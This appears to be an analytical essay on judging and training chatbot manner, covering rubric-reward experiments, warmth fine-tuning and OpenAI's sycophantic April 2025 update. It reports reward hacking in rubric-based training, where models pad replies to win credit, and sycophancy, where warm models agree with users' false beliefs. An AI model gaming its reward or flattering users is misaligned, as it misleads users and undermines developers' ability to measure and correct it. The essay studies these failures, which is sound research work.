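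A better test would ask several questions about the same set of replies. Some raters would describe the tone, others would choose the reply that best suits a described person, and others would choose the one they like. The people who had the original conversations would answer too. If raters agree that the mechanical reply is formal but disagree about whether they would want it after a death, the fault is in the rubric writer's decision to give the item "is formal" the same weight for every user, not in the item itself.

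## Training experiments that reward rubric items or warmth

A rubric that gives full marks to a stilted message of sympathy does limited harm if a developer only uses it to compare finished chatbots, because most of the chatbots' replies will be reasonable anyway. But if the developer uses the same rubric as a training reward, the chatbot learns to write whatever scores well, even if it's stilted, and any quality the rubric leaves out can get worse while the score goes up.

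Selection alone produces some of this effect. Suppose a reply's score is the sum of its real quality and some undeserved credit, such as credit for padding, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Replies that score 2 points above average are then, on average, only 1 point better in quality. Training repeats this selection many times. A small model's limited knowledge soon caps the quality of its replies, but the model can nearly always write a longer list, so later gains in score are more likely to be undeserved.

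The rubric experiments described here all use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and the method compares each reply's reward $r_j$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes replies with a positive $A_j$ more likely and the others less likely. If 15 of 16 replies to the user whose father died score 0.8, and one scores 1.0 because it also offers a next step, that reply gets an $A_j$ of 3.87. It would still get 3.87 if the developer reduced the item's weight until the gap was only 0.01, because dividing by $\sigma$ removes the size of the gap. A trivial item can therefore influence the chatbot as much as an important one when the replies' scores differ only on that item.

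### What a model gains and loses

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, describes training runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers used about 12,500 medical prompts in some runs and 19,800 science prompts in others, each with its own rubric. One LLM judge marked the replies during training. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) later re-marked them with the same rubrics, which showed how much credit the training judge had given by mistake.

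When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, it gave more mistaken credit as training went on. Among medical rubric items that the model had just started to get credit for, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made much the same kinds of mistakes. They often accepted half of a two-part requirement, or a mention of the general topic in place of a specific claim.

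A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. The researchers sorted 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts by what the judge had to check. Items that rewarded including something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that rewarded avoiding errors or obeying prohibitions carried only 8.6%. The table shows how often the medical model met the items before and after training with the better judge.

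| Type of item | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including something (all) | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Including a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Avoiding something (all) | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Being free of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Obeying prohibitions | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

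The rise in the first row added about $0.902 \times 14.9 = 13.4$ points to the average score, while the fall in avoidance subtracted about $0.086 \times 2.0 = 0.2$. Even if the trained model had failed every avoidance item, its average score would still have risen by about 9 points.

The three stronger models also rated the replies from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics. Their ratings rose for completeness (4.56 to 5.63) but fell for factual correctness (4.85 to 4.00), relevance (5.91 to 4.82), conciseness (5.71 to 2.80) and overall quality (4.91 to 3.89). The judges preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

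The second kind of judgement wasn't entirely open-ended, because the judges had instructions to score conciseness and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate reply. That describes the trained model's faults rather closely, and no people compared the replies. The drop in overall quality was much smaller on HealthBench prompts, from 4.64 to 4.41. The researchers link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the model hadn't trained on those rubrics and these judges didn't see them. A likelier reason is that the model's new habits were strongest on prompts like those in its training. Its replies to HealthBench prompts grew only from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

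The researchers warn that their explanation rests on correlations. For a given prompt, replies that met more of the inclusion items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to the number of items met (−0.01), so these replies seem to have contained more mistakes mainly because they contained more claims. To show that the rubric's balance caused the problem, they would have to train another model with more weight on avoidance. They also ran each set-up only once, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

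### Excess as a fault of tone

The study didn't test flattery or warmth, so any conclusion about tone is an inference. Many faults of manner come from doing too much of something. A third expression of sympathy can make a kind message cloying, and an explanation becomes a lecture when it covers what the user already knows. A reply meets a rubric item such as "expresses sympathy" whether it does so once or several times, and a chatbot that repeats itself is less likely to miss the item by accident.

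The style items, such as one asking for clear, jargon-free language, offer a little direct evidence. The trained model met them slightly more often, but its conciseness rating halved. A developer who looked only at the style marks would have concluded that the model's manner had improved. The model also more than doubled its use of safety disclaimers, yet its safety rating fell from 5.76 to 5.61. Advice to see a doctor can sound caring in one reply but like boilerplate when most replies include it.

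The obvious remedy is to penalise excess, but the penalties have to be large enough. Suppose that an extra sentence earns an item of weight $g$ and has a probability $p$ of breaking an avoidance item of weight $a$. Adding the sentence raises the expected score whenever

$$g > pa.$$

If the item is worth 3 and the sentence makes the reply too long half the time, a penalty of 5 isn't enough. It would have to be more than 6.

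Listing what to avoid may be easier for tone than for medicine. There are too many ways to be wrong about a drug to list them all, but a developer can probably name most of a chatbot's irritating habits after reading a few hundred replies. Prohibitions can also backfire. A rubric made up mostly of them would reward the curt reply about the rent, because it contains no flattery, repetition or needless explanation.

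### The case for rubrics

A developer who gives up rubrics needs another reward, which may be worse. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with the simplest alternative, an LLM judge that gives each reply a single mark out of 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. The best rubric method achieved a relative gain over the single-mark method of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench uses rubrics, which may favour a model trained on them, so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the model improved in other ways.

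In a further experiment, they trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and gave the judge different kinds of help.

| What the judge had besides the prompt and reply | HealthBench score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
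| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer without a rubric produced about two-thirds of the largest gain. Much of the advantage over the single-mark method may therefore come from the extra information, whatever its form.

Two of the results bear on tone. In the best method, the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall mark, instead of marking each item and adding up the weights. Such a judge could mark down the mechanical message of sympathy for being cold even if it met every item. Also, a fixed list of generic items, such as "response is concise", did worse than a rubric written for each prompt. A bereaved user and an impatient accountant probably need different criteria for tone, though developers may be tempted to use generic items such as "is friendly" because they seem to apply everywhere.

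Neither result comes from a test of tone, and the method may be harder to apply to tone. A rubric writer can take the necessary facts from a good medical answer, but a good message of sympathy shows only one way to be kind, and a rubric based on it might penalise other kind replies.

Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both training and evaluation, so some of the measured improvement could be credit the judge gave by mistake. The later study suggests that at least some of the improvement was real. Its medical model, trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, improved on HealthBench from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, as scored by GPT-4.1, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The weak judge was useful for a while, but its own scores kept rising, so they couldn't be used to tell when to stop training.

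### Rewards for empathy and a consistent persona

Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Kardia-R1*, rewarded manner more directly. They trained four small models to give emotional support in synthetic conversations, whose users were based on 671 profiles from an online forum about personality. They trained the models first on example replies, then on harder conversations with a reward in three equal parts: one for following a set format, one for naming the user's emotion correctly, and one for an LLM judge's scores on relevance, fluency, empathy, persona consistency and safety.

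The average empathy scores were as follows.

| Model | Original | Examples only | Examples and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.64 | 3.62 | 3.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.59 | 3.74 | 3.79 |
| Gemma-2B | 2.30 | 3.65 | 3.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.41 | 3.68 | 3.75 |

The examples account for at least 94% of each improvement. On persona consistency, the rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 4.39 to 4.64 but added less than 0.1 for the other three models. Yuan and colleagues call the rubric rewards crucial for balanced improvement, which seems too strong for gains this small, especially as they report no margins of error.

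GPT-5-mini gave these scores, while Qwen3-8B judged the replies during training, so the gains are unlikely to come only from one judge's biases. But GPT-5-mini used the same five criteria as the reward, so the test wouldn't detect a fault that the criteria omit, such as excessive sympathy.

Three psychology experts also compared Kardia-R1's replies with those of GPT-4o and PsyLLM, a counselling model, in 160 cases. Yuan and colleagues report that the experts preferred Kardia-R1, particularly for empathy and relevance, but don't report how often the experts agreed. When discussion didn't settle a disagreement, a language model decided, so the verdicts weren't entirely human. A bigger limitation is that the experts never compared Kardia-R1 with the version trained only on examples. Their preference therefore supports the training as a whole but doesn't show that the rewards for empathy contributed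 anything.

"Persona consistency" is also ambiguous. The judge had to check whether a reply fitted a target style, but the experts' instructions refer to the tone and behaviour specified in the user's profile. On that reading, a chatbot could earn points for sounding like the user. Many people would instead take a consistent persona to mean that the chatbot keeps its own character whoever it talks to.

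### Changing the rubric during training

A chatbot that finds a loophole in a fixed rubric can exploit it for the rest of training. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tried to close loopholes as they appeared. Before training, GPT-4.1 wrote a good reply, called an anchor, to each prompt. During training, an LLM judge compared the model's highest-scoring reply with the anchor. If the reply seemed to exploit a rubric item, the judge rewrote the item or added a prohibition. Otherwise, the judge turned the most important difference in quality between the two replies into a new or more demanding item.

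For example, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only "a script". The model wrote a Python script. After comparing it with the anchor, the judge added a requirement that the script be for a broadcast.

A reply that breaks one of the added prohibitions loses its whole reward. If $R$ is the share of items that the reply meets, and $s_k$ is 1 when it obeys prohibition $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward becomes

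$$R \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_m.$$

Extra content cannot outweigh a violation, as it can when penalties are too small. When the researchers instead averaged the prohibitions with the other rubric items, the trained model did worse on every benchmark they used.

Gemini 3 Pro compared the trained model's replies with anchor replies from GPT-4.1, and the win rate was how often it preferred the trained model's. With a fixed rubric, the win rate peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Two general rules against exploitation delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate was still improving late in the 300-step run and reached 47%. CARE also did better on Arena-Hard-2.0, a separate benchmark. On the version that corrects for style, it scored 11.8 against the fixed rubric's 1.9, so more elaborate formatting is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

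The paper also highlights a large gain in another benchmark, FollowBench, on style instructions, which specify how the model should phrase its reply. The original model scored 48.0 and CARE scored 94.7. The paper claims that fixed rubrics largely fail to achieve such gains, but the fixed rubric scored 91.0. A model can follow style instructions perfectly without people liking its tone, and the researchers didn't ask people whether they liked the tone.

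The anchors seem to be essential. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploitation when the judge had an anchor, but with only 67.1% when it didn't. For tone, somebody would have to decide what the anchor should sound like. If GPT-4.1 wrote all the anchors, the judge would look for faults by comparing replies with GPT-4.1's manner. The judge can also credit a trained model's reply for improving on the anchor, which reduces this risk, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may over-reward stylistic conformity. The veto would make this worse if the judge mistook an unusual but friendly tone for a loophole.

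### Models trained to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed only warmth, whereas a rubric covers many qualities. They follow Fiske's model in defining warmth as the degree to which a language model's replies lead users to infer positive intent.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on examples of warm replies, without a reward. To make the examples, they had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies as if the user's closest and most supportive friend were speaking, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The five models were Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o itself. The researchers confirmed that the models had become warmer using human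 ratings and SocioT, which scores how much a text sounds like a friend rather than a stranger.

The warm models gave more wrong answers than the originals on all four tests of accuracy.

| Test | Average increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 percentage points |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 percentage points |
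| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 percentage points |

The overall average increase was 7.4 percentage points. A model that used to get 10% of questions wrong would then get about 17% wrong, or roughly 70% more mistakes. The press release from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives a figure of "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which would mean a rise from 10% to between 11% and 13%. The paper's abstract gives the same range in percentage points. All four averages in the table are below that range, so the range presumably describes particular models or conditions.

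The researchers also added personal remarks and false beliefs to the questions, bringing the total to more than 400,000 responses. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, but only 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the chatbot or deferred to it. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

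Some warm replies agreed with the user even when the user had made no claim. In one case, the user asked only who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The warm version of Mistral-Small apologised for an earlier mix-up, told the user they were right and named John Swinney. The correct answer is Alex Salmond.

The researchers tested several other explanations. They also trained three of the models on replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining on new replies doesn't by itself make a model less accurate. The earlier version of the paper seems to say that the researchers made the cold replies by removing warmth from the warm ones. If so, any factual mistakes that GPT-4o introduced while making replies warmer probably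 remained in the cold ones, so those mistakes are unlikely to explain the warm models' errors.

Length doesn't explain much of the effect either. The warm models' replies were shorter than the original models', averaging 734 characters rather than 877, but adjusting for this only reduced the effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The model trained on medical rubrics became less accurate as its replies grew longer, so limiting length would not prevent both problems.

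The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on one test. A developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem. The warmth score would not have revealed it either, because SocioT does not measure whether a reply is true. Human raters asked only about warmth could also miss it, since a reply that agrees with the user may well sound friendlier than one that corrects them.

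Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn this link from human writing, in which people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting each other. The experiment doesn't test this explanation or show that warmth always reduces accuracy. In a smaller test, prompting two models to be warm also increased errors, but less consistently than training did. A company could also train for warmth and accuracy together, and the researchers acknowledge that commercial methods may balance the two better.

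The kind of warmth probably also matters. Ibrahim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite replies with the validation and reassurance a close friend would give. Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 endorsed users' stories more when acting as a friend than as a therapist, though it was comforting in both roles. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train a model on replies that comfort the sad user and then explain that the Earth is round. Training on such replies might teach a model to do both.

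## How developers judge a model's manner before release

The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained did well on most standard tests but agreed more readily with mistaken users. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT with a similar fault, although it had tested the chatbot's manner in several ways. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong and employees gave reporters further details.

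### The checks before launch

The model was an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and runs four kinds of check on it.

| Check | What it involves | Result for the April update |
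|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed datasets covering maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers talk to the model and judge how it feels to use | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Didn't track sycophancy |
| Small user tests (A/B tests) | Some users get the new model, and OpenAI compares their ratings, choices and usage | Users seemed to like it |

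The designers who do the vibe checks know the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, but the company says their verdicts also involve taste. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't included their work in its pre-launch checks.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

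An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a flattering reply normally scores 0.5 points lower than a plain one, and each of three changes raises its score by 0.2 points relative to the plain reply. With any one change, the flattering reply still scores 0.3 points lower, so training discourages it and testing that change alone reveals no problem. With all three, it scores 0.1 points higher and training encourages it.

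Thumbs-up clicks are also an odd sample of opinion. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) wonders who regularly clicks the button, since people have a more obvious reason to click thumbs-down. Each click also rates only one reply. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts, blames the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

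### An impression against good numbers

Some testers disliked how an updated OpenAI model felt, although it had good scores. OpenAI launched it because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

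Other details come only from reporting. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said users in the tests preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language.

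The two accounts differ on whether anyone named the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. OpenAI needed a better way to find out what was bothering the testers if they had only a vague feeling, but if they had named sycophancy, the people who approved the launch gave too little weight to a specific warning.

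A tester's report that a model "feels off" is easy to overrule because colleagues can't check it as they could check a report that the model praised four bad business ideas out of five. Lambert, who writes about how developers train models, estimates that a company like OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and says that researchers habitually trust measurements over gut feelings. Testers who suspect a problem could therefore collect the replies that bother them and ask colleagues to judge those replies without knowing which model wrote them.

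### What one failure can show

The mistake was to treat users' liking for a model as proof that its behaviour was good for them. The user tests may have measured users' preferences accurately, even if the experts were right. People who tried HH liked it, and may well have continued to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints that followed to OpenAI's "most vocal users", who aren't a random sample either. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 2,400 participants preferred flattering replies and came away more convinced that they were right. If most users do prefer flattery, a larger user test would have confirmed the result.

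The case also does not show that expert impressions are generally more accurate than user tests. We know about the testers' doubts because the launch went badly and OpenAI investigated. If testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well, OpenAI would have had little reason to publish their remarks. To judge how reliable such warnings are, we need to know how often testers give them about updates that turn out well.

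Let $p$ be the share of updates with a serious fault of manner, $h$ the chance that testers object to a faulty update, and $f$ the chance that they object to a sound one. The probability that an update is faulty, given that they object, is

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose that one update in ten is faulty and testers object to 80% of the faulty ones. If they also object to 10% of the sound ones, an objection is correct 47% of the time. If they object to half of the sound ones, perhaps because they dislike any change to a model they know well, an objection is correct only 15% of the time. The April case shows that testers sometimes object to a faulty update, but not how often they object to sound ones.

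We can't learn much about $h$ from it either. The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, had been in use since late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates, but they don't report whether the testers had objected to it. If the testers had approved GG, they missed a fault in March of the kind they noticed in April.

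OpenAI could estimate both rates by recording every tester's verdict before each launch and comparing it with what happened afterwards. It would also need to know how much testers agree. OpenAI says only that "some" testers had doubts, without giving the number of testers or any measure of agreement. Even Kumar's communication experts, who answered specific questions about short conversations, agreed only moderately.

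If testers can stop a launch, nobody finds out whether the updates they stopped would have been fine. One way to find out is to give some of the rejected versions to a small group of volunteers.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, and problems with personality or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

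There is good evidence that OpenAI followed through on measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward when training GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages, sycophancy fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, it fell 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

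It is less clear how far these numbers reflect what people would call sycophantic. For factual errors, the same document describes a check in which people and the LLM judge agreed on 75% of claims, but the section on sycophancy gives no such figure. Some of the improvement could therefore be credit that the scorer gave by mistake, as happened with the medical rubrics.

Outside researchers have found improvements in a related area. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, says that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. These findings are better evidence than a company's own scores, but a model can stop encouraging delusions and still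 irritate users by overpraising their essays.

None of this shows that a bad result would have stopped a launch. OpenAI later released GPT-5.2 Instant, then admitted in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026) that the earlier model could come across as "cringe", overbearing or too quick to make assumptions about users' feelings. It added that problems of tone and conversational flow don't always show up in benchmarks. Either the hands-on testing missed the fault or somebody decided that it wasn't serious enough to delay the release. OpenAI did keep the promise about known limitations in the announcement, warning that replies in languages such as Japanese and Korean could sound stilted.

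The announcement also shows how hard it is to judge a fix. In one example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant starts by assuring them that they are "not broken". OpenAI says the new model skips that unhelpful statement and goes straight to the answer. The new reply still reassures the user, though less directly. It opens by explaining that smart, attractive people struggle there too and that this isn't usually because something is wrong with them, and a later heading reads "You might not be the problem". A rater who found the first reply presumptuous might well find the second presumptuous too.

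On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering replies. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's own report shows that the updated model made more factual errors than the version from earlier that month on all six of its measures, though fewer than the August model.

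| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a health reply (characters) | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The new version's MentalHealthBench score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old version's was similar, the difference of 3.05 points has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.97 \approx 1.4$, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Shorter replies could lose points on health questions by leaving things out, but omissions wouldn't explain a rise in factual errors. Because OpenAI changed length and flattery together, these results can't show which change, if either, caused the rise.

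Infobae also reports that the technology site Mixed criticized OpenAI's announcement for including no sample conversations or comparative results on flattery. The published figures therefore show the update's drawbacks but not how much it reduced the model's flattery.

### Pressure to please

Commercial pressure could also affect how OpenAI weighs users' reactions. After GPT-5's release, some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

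A year later, Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company concealed features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and draw people into spending more time on it (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*). Lambert, writing just after the rollback, thought the April update was a training and evaluation error rather than a deliberate attempt to hook users. People who train model behaviour at several companies had told him that they weren't thinking about user retention. That could be true even if, as the Times reported, the people who approve launches look at how many users come back.

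OpenAI has also tried not to choose one manner for everybody. In its first account of the rollback, it acknowledged that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users, and it has since let people choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". In October 2026, according to Tom's Guide, it removed most of the detailed style rules from its Model Spec, so that tone should now depend on each person's preferences. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI cut or played down kindness, curiosity and love of humanity as if they were matters of style.

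The new approach suits people's divided tastes, but it makes a vibe check harder. A tester can compare a reply with a written rule on tone more easily than with the preferences of a user they have never met. The graduate students who judged tone on behalf of a described user had trouble with a similar task. A user's preference is also an incomplete guide, since someone who wants a friendly chatbot isn't necessarily asking it to agree with them.

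### Leaving users out of the judgement

*Claude's Character* (2024) describes how Anthropic trained the personality of Claude 3 without using human ratings of replies.

1. Researchers write a list of traits in the first person. One says that Claude doesn't just tell people what it thinks they want to hear.
2. Claude writes messages that a user might send and that are relevant to a trait, such as questions about values.
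3. Claude writes several replies to each message with the list of traits in view.
4. Claude ranks its replies by how well they fit the traits.
5. The rankings train a preference model, which plays the role of a reward model.

People still write and adjust the traits, and closely check how each one changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic doesn't report how often two researchers agreed in these checks, or how often people would have agreed with Claude's rankings. Anthropic described this method in June 2024 and expected it to change, so the company may train its current models differently.

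Lambert quotes a remark by the researcher John Schulman that helps explain why a developer might leave users out of the judging. Schulman thinks it matters whether the person who rates a reply also wrote the prompt, and that too few people have studied this. He suspects that sycophancy results when the same person does both, especially when that person is a user. If he is right, users may not be the best judges of manner. The votes in Chatbot Arena and MultiPref can't confirm his suspicion, because the datasets differ in too many other ways.

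Anthropic's method rewards replies that fit the model's own idea of a trait, rather than replies that please a particular user. If Claude mistakes long-windedness for thoughtfulness, it will rank long-winded replies higher, and only the researchers' checks would catch the problem. Many people found Claude 3 more engaging, but Anthropic cautions that an engaging model doesn't necessarily have a good character, and that an excessive desire to engage people would be a fault.

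The news site Big Technology reports that Anthropic also looks at whether Claude shows the intended traits in new situations. This is a demanding test because the same personality prompt can lead to different behaviour in a negotiation and in a conversation about someone's troubles. The test still needs reliable judges to decide whether a reply counts as witty or kind.

OpenAI has used experts mainly to help define good behaviour in conversations about mental health. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. LLM judges scored the safety tests it published at the same time. According to Digital Trends, more than 80 licensed experts later helped shape a benchmark that checks whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help. People tend to agree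 more about these behaviours, which are mostly visible, than about whether a reply was warm.

Companies that supply raters have also tested personality through whole conversations. After the complaints about GPT-5, Surge AI had 490 paid evaluators compare it with GPT-4o in 850 conversations, without telling them which model was which. The evaluators spent 750 hours on the task, or about 53 minutes per conversation. Because they talked to the models themselves, they didn't have to guess how a reply would feel to somebody else. But someone paid to discuss a problem for an hour may react differently to flattery or a lack of friendliness than someone who came to the chatbot for help.
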